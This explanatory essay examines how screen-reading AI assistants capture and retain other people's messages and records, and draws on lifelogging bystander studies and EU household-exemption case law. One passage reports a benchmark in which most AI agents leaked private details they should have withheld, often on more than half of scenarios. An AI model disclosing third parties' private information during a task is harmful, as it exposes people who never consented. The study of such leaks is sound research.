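# Other People's Privacy When AI Assistants Watch a User's Screen

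## How an AI assistant comes to see other people's messages and records

A screen-reading assistant is AI software that takes in what a phone or computer displays, as pictures or text, to answer questions about it, remember it or act on it. The user agrees to this when switching the software on, but much of what appears on the screen comes from other people or concerns them, such as messages they wrote, photographs of them and records an employer keeps about them. Here, a third party is someone who is not the user but whose messages, records or image the assistant captures. Privacy policies often use "third party" to mean a company that receives data, but "outside recipient" is a clearer name for such a company.

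Encryption does not help the third party much. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and the recipient's devices can read it, but the assistant runs on the recipient's device, where the message is already plain text. The network researcher Nabil Benamar points out in CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* that the sender cannot know whether the recipient's assistant has read the message.

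Suppose Ana's laptop runs an AI assistant that reads her screen. One afternoon, the screen shows a group chat with six friends, an email from her sister about a diagnosis she has just received, and a work spreadsheet of 40 clients. The assistant captures information about 47 other people, plus anyone the friends gossip about, but only Ana has agreed to this. The friends and the sister chose to write to Ana, while the clients may never have heard of her. The household exemption in European data protection law, which covers purely personal activity, might apply to the chat but cannot apply to the spreadsheet.

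### Screenshots, accessibility text and stored data

Most assistants that work through the screen use screenshots. The software sends each screenshot to text recognition, which turns the letters into searchable characters, or to a vision-language model, an AI model that accepts images as well as text and can interpret a layout, a chart or a face. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared ten systems that operate phones on a user's behalf. All ten took screenshots, and four added a text feed. Screenshots are attractive because they work with any app. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test suite for agents that operate computers, relies on screenshots alone in its main results because many apps do not supply clean text about their contents.

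A screenshot captures whatever the user could see at that moment, including profile pictures and the preview of an unrelated message that pops up in the corner. It misses anything scrolled out of view or hidden under another window, and some apps set a screenshot block, which tells the operating system to keep their windows out of captures. Even so, the screenshot contains more than the task needs. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send a beach photo to Bob. While finding Bob, the assistant sees other contacts, previews of their messages and unrelated photographs. This is incidental exposure, meaning that content is visible but not needed for the task.

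Models read screenshots well. Cen and colleagues built 50 fictional user profiles, planted 2,960 private details from them in screens from 16 apps, and found that the best model recovered up to 82.5% of the details. From a series of screens, models could also infer a user's profile about 70% of the time. The profiles described the users and not their contacts, so these figures are only indirect evidence about third parties. Still, a model that can extract the user's name and habits from a chat window should have little trouble extracting the other person's name.

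An assistant can also read the screen through the operating system's accessibility interface. Operating systems provide this interface so that screen readers can speak the display aloud to blind users, but other software can request the same access. According to Android Developers, Google's documentation for app makers, an accessibility service can retrieve a window's content as a tree of objects. Each object represents one element, such as a button or a block of text, and typically includes the element's type, text and position.

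The tree can include hidden and off-screen elements that a screenshot would miss, as *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains, but it can also omit things that are plainly visible. If Ana's spreadsheet shows 25 rows at a time, a screenshot captures 25 clients, while the tree may hold more, depending on the app. The tree mostly leaves out pictures. Kaspersky's *Dear diary*, a security company's review of an assistant that works this way on Macs, reports that the assistant picks up window titles, blocks of text, image captions and typing, among other things, but not photographs, video or sound. If a video call displays live captions, however, the assistant can take in what people say as text.

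Developers also leave some descriptions out of the tree. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) reports that, in the newer of the two collections of Android screens it examined, about 43% of the elements needing a description had none. For input controls, the share was 73%. The missing descriptions are a serious problem for blind users and a lesser one for assistants. They probably do little to protect the privacy of Ana's friends, because a chat message is already text and needs no separate description.

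An assistant can also skip the screen and go directly to the data an app has stored. The user connects a mailbox or a calendar, and the assistant searches it through a programming interface, a channel that the app's maker provides for other software. Apple's iCloud Mail became available to ChatGPT this way in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Versioonimärkmed* (2026), the Estonian edition of the company's release notes. Stored data goes back much further than what is on the screen. Ana's mailbox may hold fifteen years of emails from her sister, though her laptop displayed only one that afternoon. But the assistant can search only the apps that the user has connected. If an app has no stable programming interface, the assistant has to work through the screen, according to *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026).

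Products combine these methods, which can expose more than any one method alone. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the documentation for a screenshot-based memory feature that has since been retired, describes the assistant using the screen to identify which file or Slack thread the user means and then opening that source directly. A few lines of a colleague's message on the screen can therefore lead the assistant to the whole conversation.

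### Capture on request and continuous capture

How often the software captures the screen matters as much as how it does so. With capture on request, the user asks each time. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a key press that attaches the front window to a chat, as a screenshot plus any text the app makes available. It suggests attaching a Slack thread and asking what the participants decided and whether the user must reply. Capture on request therefore includes third parties' information too, but each request captures only one window, which the user has looked at and decided to share.

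Continuous capture runs in the background without a new request each time. The best-known case is Microsoft Recall, which regularly saves pictures of a Windows PC's screen. The user decides once, at setup, before most of the captured messages exist. An assistant carrying out a task falls somewhere between continuous capture and capture on request. Ana asks once, and the software may then capture the whole screen at every step until it finishes.

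OpenAI advises users of its continuous feature to pause it for sensitive communications unless the people involved have agreed. A reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* welcomed a similar warning about calls but doubted that very many people would comply, though pausing takes one click. Pausing in time is harder with email. A user can anticipate a call, but she learns that her sister's email is about a diagnosis only by opening it, when the software has already captured it.

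### What happens to the sister's email

After the assistant captures an email, text recognition turns the picture into characters, or the accessibility tree supplies them directly. A model then works out who wrote what to whom. This processing may happen on the user's laptop or on the provider's servers. Chronicle, for example, sent selected screenshots and recognised text to OpenAI's servers.

A model then condenses several minutes of activity into a summary. The sister's three careful paragraphs might become one line saying that Ana read about her sister's diagnosis and looked up a hospital. The MacStories reviewer found a colleague named in one of his own summaries, under the heading "Important non-obvious context about the user", because the two had briefly exchanged messages. These systems tend to record third parties in this way, as facts about the user.

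The assistant then stores a summary, which can outlast its source. Deleting the screenshot does not delete the note that a model wrote from it, and if Ana later deletes the email because the sister asks her to, the note remains. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* warns that an assistant becomes a separate data store, containing details the user has forgotten or deleted. The provider may also hold copies. Cen and colleagues mention logs for detecting abuse, which cloud services may keep for up to 30 days by default.

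Weeks later, Ana asks the assistant to help her plan a busy Friday. The software searches its notes, retrieves the one about the hospital and adds it to the prompt, the text the model works from. If the model runs in the cloud, the software sends the note there as part of the request. The model then uses the note, perhaps harmlessly, to suggest that Ana leave the afternoon free for a visit.

Or Ana asks for a message to her manager explaining why she needs Friday off. If the draft mentions her sister's diagnosis and is sent, the manager learns about the sister's health. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested for this kind of disclosure with 117 everyday requests in a simulated set of personal apps, each involving some items the assistant should share and some it should withhold. Twelve of the fifteen AI agents tested disclosed something they should have withheld in more than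 half of the scenarios, and the average was 67.9%. In 18 of the scenarios, the item to withhold was simply next to the right one on the screen.

Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that provoke leaks, so these numbers do not estimate how often assistants leak in ordinary use. The researchers interpret their results as a ranking of agents. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%. Both completed most of the tasks, so an assistant does not have to leak private details to be useful.

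### Contextual integrity

One could say that the sister lost her privacy only when the email reached the manager, or that she lost it earlier, at capture. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives a way to argue about this. Her *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information. A flow of information respects privacy when it fits those norms, so information can be private without being secret. The sister, for example, wanted Ana to know. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes any such flow by five parameters. One of them, the transmission principle, covers the conditions attached to the flow, such as "in confidence" or "with the subject's consent".

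| Parameter | The sister's email | The assistant's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The sister | Ana's laptop, under a setting Ana chose |
| Recipient | Ana | The assistant, and its provider if the processing happens on the provider's servers |
| Subject | The sister | The sister |
| Type of information | A diagnosis, in her own words | The diagnosis, a summary of it and whatever a model infers |
| Terms of transmission | In confidence, between sisters | Ana's settings and the provider's terms, which the sister has never seen |

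Ana's right to read the email does not by itself justify letting the assistant read it. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about street cameras. Anybody on the street could have seen the people being filmed, but they could have seen that person too, and they cannot see the camera's operator. The camera therefore changes the terms on which the same information is shared. An analysis has to state all five parameters to capture such changes, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, insist that leaving one out makes it inconclusive. They also warn against treating the law as a substitute for norms, because photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy.

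A mismatch between the columns is only a prima facie violation. Nissenbaum does not want a theory that rejects every new practice, so she also weighs the interests of the people affected, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting itself. In medicine, patients who fear that their information will be passed on may lie to their doctors or stay away. A family could suffer a similar loss if a sister writes less because she expects software to read her email. Other captures are easier to justify. If a friend in the group chat proposes dinner on Thursday and the assistant puts it in Ana's calendar, probably no one would object.

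There are no settled norms for this yet. People accept that a spam filter processes their email, so the complaint cannot be only that software processes the text. How the software then uses the text seems to matter a good deal, but use is not among Nissenbaum's five parameters. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add it, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

### How the copy differs from Ana's memory

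Confiding in someone has always been risky. Ana could remember the email for decades, repeat it at dinner or forward a screenshot to a cousin. One of Nissenbaum's examples, which involves no computer, is a friend who reveals the details of a troubled marriage. If the assistant only did what Ana could already do, the sister would have little new to complain about.

A forwarded screenshot shows one exchange that Ana chose, while continuous capture records everyone who appears on her screen. Kaspersky cites forensic tests in which two hours of normal computer use produced around 3,500 logged events. Ana's memory of 40 clients is patchy, and nobody else can search it, but she or anyone else at her laptop can search a folder of summaries and find every mention of a name. The summaries also stay intact unless somebody deletes them.

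These differences are smaller than they look for the email, since Ana's mailbox was already searchable and permanent. They are much larger for a chat message that its author set to disappear, or a client record that Ana glanced at once. In every case, the new problem is that other people don't know the assistant is seeing their information. A friend who worries about Ana's discretion can ask her to keep something quiet or stop telling her things, but the six people in the group chat do not know there is anything to ask about. Kaspersky observes that a self-destructing message does not protect them if the assistant has already copied the text from her screen.

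## Lifelogging cameras: what wearers and bystanders did and said

Researchers studied a similar problem long before AI assistants could read a screen. In lifelogging, a person wears a camera that automatically takes a picture at short intervals to record the day. The wearer has agreed to this, but most bystanders, meaning the people whom a camera or microphone captures in a physical place, have not. Unlike Ana's sister, though, bystanders are nearby and can at least see the device.

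SenseCam was an early lifelogging camera that Microsoft researchers developed as a memory aid. *Encountering SenseCam* (Nguyen, Marcu and colleagues, 2009) studied how people in two North American and two European locations reacted to the idea of being recorded by one. The study used a method called paratyping, which *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) explains. Volunteers carry short questionnaires through an ordinary day and hand them to people they have just dealt with, who mail back their answers. The respondents therefore have a real encounter in mind, even if the recording is hypothetical.

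The SenseCam researchers presented the camera mainly as an aid for people with poor memory or sight, and Denning and colleagues point out that this may have affected the answers. The purpose people are told probably matters for screen-watching software too. If Ana were blind, her sister might happily accept software that read her emails aloud to Ana but still dislike software that stored a summary of them.

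### Strangers in cafés

Denning and colleagues tested a device with no such purpose. In spring and summer 2013, one researcher sat in Seattle cafés wearing a mock-up of augmented-reality glasses, which show digital information in front of the eyes. The mock-up had a camera that did not work. A second researcher then interviewed 31 customers over 12 sessions in eight cafés.

The interviewers favoured customers who seemed to have noticed the glasses, but 11 of the 31 people they interviewed had not. Sixteen people were indifferent to being near such a device, 12 reacted negatively and one reacted positively. Seventeen wanted the wearer to ask permission before recording, seven did not want this or did not care, and seven gave no usable answer. Some of the 17 thought this was impractical or felt helpless to insist on it.

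Several people said that phones and security cameras already record them whenever they go out, so the glasses made little difference. Not all of them were pleased about being recorded, and some of their indifference looks like resignation. Their argument does not work for a private email, because someone who walks into a café expects strangers to see her, while Ana's sister did not expect strangers to see what she wrote about her diagnosis.

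Other worries apply more strongly to a screen than to a camera. A foster parent feared that footage could identify her foster children, and a woman who worked in social services feared that violent ex-partners could use it to find their victims. Someone must recognise a face to identify a person in a photograph, whereas a case file or an email usually includes a name, and often an address.

### A week with a camera around the neck

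In *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers using Wearable Cameras* (2014), Hoyle, Templeman and colleagues had 36 undergraduates at Indiana University wear a phone on a bright red lanyard from Monday to Friday. The phone took a picture every five minutes between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. Wearers could pause it for up to an hour or delete up to the last hour of pictures. Each evening they reviewed the day's pictures on a website and marked those they would not be comfortable sharing with various audiences, from close friends to everyone.

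The researchers analysed 14,744 pictures from the three middle days. The students were willing to share 92.4% of them with every audience. They dealt with sensitive moments mainly by stopping the camera from taking pictures, and they paused it about twice a day on average. Only seven students ever used the button that deleted recent pictures.

Hoyle and colleagues concluded that wearers care about bystanders' privacy, and the students' stated opinions support this. In private places, 61% thought a wearer should have bystanders' consent, and 67% thought bystanders should at least know what the device was doing. For public places, the figures were 40% and 56%. The students' behaviour gives weaker support. About 70% of pauses were for using the bathroom or because recording was prohibited. Only 5.4% were to avoid photographing someone nearby, and another 5.2% were because someone was naked.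 The students were also as willing to share pictures with people in them as pictures without.

Price, Stuart and colleagues ran a similar study at the University of Exeter (*Logging you, Logging me*, 2017). They gave 26 students, in seven groups of friends, housemates or classmates, a red plastic camera with a flashing light and a label announcing that photography was in progress. Over about five days, the cameras took 5,628 pictures. All the students said they had thought about other people's privacy. They were more willing to share pictures of people they were interacting with (81.7%) than of other people (72.5%), though the interviews suggest they may just have found strangers less interesting.

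Five students had noticed someone who was uncomfortable but did not ask for pictures to be deleted. Three deleted the pictures anyway and two kept them. Price and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Soumyadeb Chowdhury and others in which lifeloggers showed little concern for bystanders. Most wearers seem to have had some concern for other people, but they often did not act on it when nobody asked them to.

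The wearers' concern also depended on cues that a screen rarely provides. Seeing a bathroom door reminds a wearer to pause the camera. One British student, whose flatmate had asked her not to take pictures, switched the camera off whenever they were in the same room. She told the interviewers, "I wasn't aware that I was wearing it until I saw someone" who did not want to be photographed. Ana has no such cue when she opens the email about the diagnosis, because her sister is not in the room and the email opens in the same window as a newsletter.

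No wearer in the American study reported a conflict with bystanders, and 26 of the 36 reported positive interest from them. But only 24 said that nobody had asked them to pause or stop recording, which suggests that about a third had been asked. One roommate avoided the wearer for the rest of the study. In Exeter, seven students said they had been asked to delete pictures, each by only one or two friends or flatmates.

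Strangers seldom objected, but people who knew the wearer objected more often. This is a little encouraging for screens, where many of the third parties are friends and relatives who would feel able to complain if they knew an assistant was watching, but it doesn't help Ana's 40 clients.

### Rules for wearing the camera

Both studies ran under ethics rules, which probably prevented some objections. Paul Kelly and colleagues had published an ethical framework for health research with worn cameras in 2013, but universities still had to work out the details. *Challenges in Running Wearable Camera-Related User Studies* (Hoyle, Kapadia and Crandall, 2015) lists unclear law and differing expectations of privacy among the problems the researchers met. The Indiana researchers consulted the university's lawyers as well as its ethics board. In Exeter, the ethics board worried particularly about students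 posting pictures on social media without permission.

The American students had to keep the camera off in dormitory rooms and hallways unless the others present agreed. They also had to remove it where photography was prohibited, such as in locker rooms, and could wear it at work only with the employer's consent. The British students had to put the camera in a pocket if anyone objected. Both groups carried cards explaining the study or giving the researchers' contact details. In Indiana, a bystander could use the card to have the researchers remove a picture without involving the wearer, but nobody contacted either team.

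A screen-reading assistant would need quite different arrangements to give third parties the same protection:

| Rule for the worn camera | Difficulty on a screen |
|---|---|
| A label tells people that the camera is taking pictures | The sender of a message never sees the user's device |
| The wearer removes the camera in private places unless those present agree | Private and ordinary messages appear in the same window, and the people concerned are elsewhere |
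| The wearer puts the camera away when someone objects | The third party must first learn that the assistant exists |
| A bystander can have the researchers delete a picture | The provider would have to find every capture and summary that mentions the person |

Some wearers went further than the rules required. Two got agreement from their sorority housemates, and one professor let a class vote on the camera. Ana could likewise ask the six friends in her group chat, but she could hardly ask everyone who might email her.

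### What silence meant

Hoyle and colleagues took the lack of opposition as a sign that bystanders accept lifelogging cameras. Some clearly did. Friends posed for pictures, and in Exeter some people who were wary at first relaxed after learning that the wearer could delete anything they disliked. Ana may not be able to promise this, since an assistant's summaries can remain after its screenshots are deleted.

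Other bystanders did not notice the camera or did not recognize it. More than a third of the people interviewed in Seattle had not noticed a pair of glasses with a camera attached. In Exeter, one student's camera had lost its label, and people thought she was wearing a heart monitor. Price and colleagues had heard similar stories and suspect that people do not like to ask strangers about a possible medical device. Strangers in a pub leaned in to read another student's label but said nothing.

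Some people kept quiet about their discomfort to be polite. One Exeter student learned from a flatmate that another person in the house "felt weird about it", though that person never told her. Both studies relied on wearers to report how bystanders felt, so if the flatmate had also kept quiet, the housemate's silence would have looked like acceptance. There may well have been other cases that wearers never heard about.

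A recent survey suggests that many people who dislike a camera would react without speaking. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 293 people in mainland China what they would do in six scenarios where someone near them was recording with camera glasses. Respondents could give more than one answer. Depending on the scenario, 52–80% would avoid the camera, 31–51% would protest without words, and 26–51% would ask the wearer to stop. Only 10–15% would accept the recording, except at work, where 35% would. Wang and colleagues suggest that workplace dynamics may discourage people from resisting.

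These are predictions about imagined situations, and people may well be less willing to confront a wearer in a real gym than they say in a questionnaire. But a wearer could easily miss the most common response, avoidance. If someone objected by moving to another table, the wearer could still truthfully report that nobody complained.

Bystanders' silence is therefore weak evidence that they accept even a visible camera. It is almost no evidence that third parties accept an assistant that reads a user's screen, because they seldom know about it.

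### What wearers offer and bystanders want

Wang and colleagues also surveyed 232 current or potential wearers, fewer than a quarter of whom had used camera glasses. The six scenarios were set on a street, in a shopping mall, meeting room, hospital and gym, and at a private party. Wearers rated how willing they were to tell bystanders five things, such as the purpose of the recording and whether AI would analyse it, and to take five protective measures, such as blurring faces. Bystanders rated how much they wanted wearers to do each of these. All ratings used seven-point scales.

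Bystanders were more concerned about privacy than wearers, with average ratings of 5.07 and 4.59. However, only two of the ten items differed significantly between the groups across all the scenarios. Bystanders wanted more control over the sharing of recordings than wearers would give them, and they expected more strongly that wearers would ask for consent in advance. The differences were larger in the gym, at 1.04 points for sharing and 0.81 for consent.

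Wang and colleagues call the gaps "structural incompatibilities", which seems too strong when the groups did not differ significantly overall on the other eight items. A wearer who would explain the recording and blur faces is offering bystanders quite a lot. Still, consent and control over sharing are the items that would let a bystander refuse. People who use an AI assistant that reads their screen might be just as reluctant to give friends a veto over what it captures.

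Knowing the wearer did not remove the difference in concern. It was largest, at 0.79 points, at the private party, where friends were recording friends. This matters for screens because the third parties who appear on them are often friends. The party results suggest that Ana could be wrong to assume her friends are relaxed about her assistant just because they are relaxed about her.

Wearers who were more familiar with the glasses were less concerned about privacy, but bystanders' concern was high at every level of familiarity. The survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that using the glasses reduced anyone's concern. If use does reduce concern, and screen-reading assistants have the same effect, the people who have run continuous capture the longest will be the least inclined to pause it for others.

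Only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers thought the small light that shows when the glasses are recording was sufficient. Common complaints were that people overlook the light, do not know what it means or cannot see it in bright surroundings. Most people in both groups supported adding a sound. A screen-reading assistant can show its user an icon, but Ana's sister would not see a light or hear a sound on Ana's laptop.

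In a second study, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten pairs, each made up of a researcher or designer and an experienced user of smart glasses, about twelve ways to protect bystanders. These included clearer signals, gestures or markers that bystanders could use to refuse recording, automatic blurring, and watermarks that make a recording traceable. All of them had drawbacks. For instance, a signal that people notice also interrupts them, and a system for refusing makes bystanders responsible for protecting themselves.

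Someone who is not there cannot use gestures or markers. Automatic protection could work on a screen, but the usual rule for cameras would protect the wrong people. BystandAR, a system that Wang and colleagues describe, uses eye tracking and sound to identify the people a wearer is interacting with, and treats everyone else as bystanders. The same rule on Ana's laptop would hide the names in the sidebar but leave her sister's email exposed, because Ana is reading it.

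Smart glasses are becoming common. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports that shipments of smart glasses without displays more than tripled from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled again in 2025. The paper surveys 163 research papers, 103 of them from 2024 or later, and treats privacy as one of several constraints on everyday use, alongside others such as energy and delay. A man in one of the Seattle cafés predicted that people would be "clued in" once such glasses became popular. He may be right, since people can learn to recognise the glasses. People could also learn that many laptops run screen-reading assistants, but they would still have to guess whether Ana's does.

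### Screens in the pictures

Worn cameras also photographed screens, which allows a more direct comparison with AI assistants that watch them. In the American study, the students were willing to share 87.2% of the pictures that showed a computer monitor and 94.6% of those that did not. When they gave reasons for withholding a picture, they mentioned objects in it more often than people (30.7% against 18.4%), and the researchers noticed that these pictures often contained monitors. *Sensitive Lifelogs* (2015), a later paper by Hoyle and others, again noted concern about confidential information on screens, according to Price and colleagues.

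The British students did not have this concern. They were willing to share 80.4% of the pictures that showed a monitor and 80.9% of those that didn't, whereas the presence of alcohol or tobacco made a large difference. Price and colleagues suggest that the American sample, mostly students of computing, may have been more aware of privacy. One British student said that the screens showed only "normal stuff or Netflix or my Facebook". A Facebook page consists largely of what other people have written and posted, but the student called it "my Facebook" and judged its sensitivity as if everything on it were the student's own. Users of screen-reading assistants may well do the same with their inboxes.

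In *Enhancing Lifelogging Privacy by Detecting Screens*, Korayem, Templeman and colleagues (2016) write that screens may be lifeloggers' greatest privacy concern. That is probably too general, given the British results, but screens were common. Not counting phones, tablets and televisions, they appeared in 28.6% of the 2,742 pictures the researchers used from the Indiana study.

*ScreenAvoider* (2014), by the same team, had proposed a system for finding such pictures. For the 2016 paper, the team trained a neural network on pictures from their own lifelogs and tested it on the students'. It correctly classified pictures as having a monitor or not 91.5% of the time, while a program that always answered "no" would have scored 71.4%. At one setting, it found 88% of the pictures with monitors, and 80% of the pictures it flagged had one. At a more cautious setting, it found 95%, but only about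 60% of the pictures it flagged had one. The more cautious setting is often better for a lifelogger, because losing a few harmless pictures out of thousands hardly matters.

The network was much worse at recognising what was on the monitor. When Korayem and colleagues tested whether it could distinguish Facebook, Gmail, Apple's Messages and everything else, it was right 54.2% of the time on pictures from their own lifelogs, against 25% for guessing. It did even worse on the students' pictures.

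A lifelogger can discard every picture that contains a monitor and still have a record of most of the day. But an assistant that reads the screen has no other input, so its software has to select which parts of the display to leave out, as current screen filters try to do. Today's models can read those parts far better than the 2016 network could. Deciding what counts as sensitive is harder. The lifelogging researchers left this to the wearers and did not ask the people whose emails and posts were on the monitors.

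## The household exemption, from a web page to a camera on a house

European law also lets people decide how to treat other people's data in private life, within limits that the courts have drawn quite tightly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, covers the processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Processing includes collecting, storing, consulting and deleting that data, so an assistant that captures the email from Ana's sister is processing the sister's personal data. Without an exception, Ana might owe her sister many of the duties that a company owes its customers.

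Article 2(2)(c) exempts from the GDPR anything that a natural person (a human, not a company) does with personal data as part of a "purely personal or household activity". Recital 18, a passage in the preamble that courts use to interpret the article, adds that the activity must have "no connection to a professional or commercial activity". Its examples are correspondence, keeping addresses, and social networking and other online activity in a personal context. Under the recital's last sentence, however, the GDPR still covers "controllers or processors" that supply the tools people use to handle data in such activities, so the company behind Ana's assistant may be covered even if Ana is exempt.

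The exemption dates from the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive. According to van de Sloot's *Home is where the heart is* (2023), the European Commission proposed it because it thought private use of data was unlikely to invade anyone's privacy, and because it did not want a privacy law to intrude on private life. The Commission's original example was an electronic diary, though the final text mentioned correspondence and address lists instead. An assistant's notes on Ana's day are comparable to a diary, except that Ana does not choose the entries.

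### Four judgments and a doorbell

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has decided four main cases on the exemption. All four interpret the 1995 directive, but the GDPR kept the exemption's wording.

In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in the Swedish parish of Alseda, made web pages on her home computer for parishioners preparing for Confirmation. According to a CJEU press release, the pages described her and 18 colleagues in a mildly humorous way, with their names, hobbies and, in several cases, telephone numbers. She also mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. Prosecutors charged her with breaking Sweden's data protection law.

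The CJEU's *Lindqvist* judgment (2003) limited the exemption to activities that are part of private or family life. Publishing data on the internet, where an indefinite number of people could read it, was clearly not such an activity, even though Lindqvist was unpaid and worked at home. The Swedish government and the Court's Advocate General, an adviser whose opinions do not bind the judges, had wanted to keep non-commercial pages like hers outside EU law altogether, but the Court refused.

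Ana publishes nothing, so *Lindqvist* alone would not take her outside the household exemption. *Ryneš* (2014) is a bigger problem for her. František Ryneš and his family had suffered attacks on their Czech home for several years, and in October 2007 he fixed a camera under the eaves. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, and it overwrote old recordings when the disk was full. The system had no monitor, and only Ryneš had direct access to the recordings. Soon afterwards, somebody broke a window in his home with a catapult, and the police were able to identify two suspects from the recordings. One of them asked whether the camera was legal. The Czech data protection office found that Ryneš had broken the law by recording people without their consent, not informing them and not reporting the system to the office.

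The CJEU held that the exemption did not cover Ryneš. Its reasoning, which EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš* reproduces in full, begins with the principle that exceptions to a fundamental right must be narrow. The word "purely" excludes activities that are only partly personal. A camera that covers a public space, "even partially", is "directed outwards from the private setting" of its owner.

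Two passages in the ruling make it less strict. The Court accepted that correspondence and address books remain exempt even if they "incidentally" concern the private lives of others. It also pointed out that the directive took account of Ryneš's interest in protecting his family and property, so his camera could be lawful even without the exemption. Woods (2014), in *Bringing data protection home*, saw that the ruling might apply to more than fixed cameras, which matters for camera glasses.

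The Court's reasoning did not depend on who saw the recordings, so a person can evidently lose the exemption without publishing anything. The CJEU's *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018) concerned informal notes, not kept on a computer, that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took while going from door to door. They wrote down the names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances of the people they met, without those people's knowledge, as a memory aid for later visits. The religious community gave its members guidance on taking notes and allocated areas to them, but maintained that it did not require anyone to take notes and did not know what they contained.

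The Witnesses argued that preaching happens in a domestic setting, the home of the person who opens the door. The Court replied that "personal or household" describes the activity of the person processing the data, not of the person whose data it is. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, it said preaching "extends beyond the private sphere" of the preacher. Freedom of religion did not change this. The Court added that members passed some of the data to their congregations, which kept lists of people who wanted no more visits. It considered that this made the data available to a potentially unlimited number of people. Van de Sloot finds that last claim far-fetched, which seems right.

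This case is the closest of the four to an assistant with a memory. Ana's software also keeps notes about people without their knowledge, for her to use the next time she deals with them. But the Witnesses were visiting strangers as part of an organised activity, whereas Ana is reading messages from people who chose to write to her.

In *Buivids* (2019), the Court refused the household exemption to Sergejs Buivids, who had filmed officers in a Latvian police station while he was making a statement and posted the film on a video-sharing site. Van de Sloot attributes the refusal both to the unlimited audience and to Buivids having filmed outside a private setting. The Court left the Latvian judges to decide whether a separate exemption for journalism applied.

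The opponent in these cases was a prosecutor or a regulator, but in the English case of *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), the person recorded sued the owner of the equipment herself. Mary Fairhurst's neighbour, Jon Woodard, had installed a Ring doorbell and several cameras after an attempt to steal his car. A judge at Oxford County Court found that he had harassed her and broken the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR. The judge accepted that preventing crime could justify the doorbell's pictures, but not the sound, because the devices could pick up conversations well beyond the area they filmed. County court judgments do not bind other courts, but the case shows that a private individual can win a data protection claim against another over ordinary consumer equipment. However, Fairhurst knew about the cameras and could see where they pointed.

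### What decides whether an activity is private

Publishing to an unlimited audience is the clearest way to lose the exemption, but the GDPR does not mention it. Members of the European Parliament tried and failed to add it, after the national data protection authorities objected that a blog does not stop being personal just because anyone can read it. Van de Sloot concludes that the GDPR arguably overrules the Court on this point, but regulators have not read it that way. Van Mil and Quintais (2022), in *A Matter of (Joint) control*, note that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, still applies the criteria from *Lindqvist* and *Ryneš*. The EDPB also considers how well the people know each other, the scale and frequency of the processing, and the harm it might do.

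Ryneš lost because his camera filmed beyond his private sphere. The EDPB gives the example of a man who films his own fenced garden, which only his family regularly enters. He is exempt as long as the camera does not cover any public space or a neighbour's land. This test suits a camera better than a screen. Ana's laptop does not film her friends, who sent their messages to it, but it can display public web pages and, during a video call, the inside of a colleague's kitchen.

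The user's purpose matters less than one might expect. Ryneš had a good reason for his camera and still lost. The Advocate General in his case argued that the law's scope cannot depend on a person's intentions, because nobody can check them and they make no difference to the people recorded. The Court did mention purpose in the Jehovah's Witnesses case, but it was asking whether the activity aimed to make data accessible to others, which an outsider can observe. Ana's good intentions towards her sister are therefore unlikely to determine whether the exemption applies.

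A link to work weighs heavily against the exemption, because the recital expressly excludes activities with such a link. Unpaid activity for an organisation can have the same effect, as it did in the Jehovah's Witnesses case. While the GDPR was being drafted, the national authorities argued for softer wording, but the legislators kept the stricter phrase. The authorities thought that someone who blogs about a job in a florist's shop and mentions customers and colleagues should not automatically fall outside the exemption.

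Latvian law exempts video surveillance for personal purposes, but not large-scale surveillance of public space or cases where people use technical aids to structure the information. This approach would be much stricter on assistants if it were extended to screens, because an assistant's memory mostly works by structuring information.

### Whether the user shares control with the provider

When the household exemption does not apply, responsibility for the data under the GDPR falls mainly on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process it. Two or more parties that decide this together are joint controllers, and the person the data is about can enforce her rights against any of them. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties.

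The CJEU has set a low threshold for joint control. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), it held that a business with a Facebook page shared control with Facebook over visitors' data, although it received only anonymous statistics. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a website that embedded Facebook's "Like" button was a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did afterwards. The Jehovah's Witnesses community was a joint controller with its preachers because it organised, coordinated and encouraged their work, even if it never saw their notes.

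By the same logic, someone who puts an Amazon Echo in the living room might share control with Amazon over recordings of the guests. De Conca (2020) argues in *Between a rock and a hard place* that a court should not reach this result, though it could. The owner helped cause the collection, because she chose the device and could have pressed the mute button. But she did not decide which data the speaker records or how long Amazon keeps it, which regulators treat as the essential elements of how data is processed. And when the speaker picks up a guest's conversation while the owner is asking for a song, recording the guest serves no purpose of hers.

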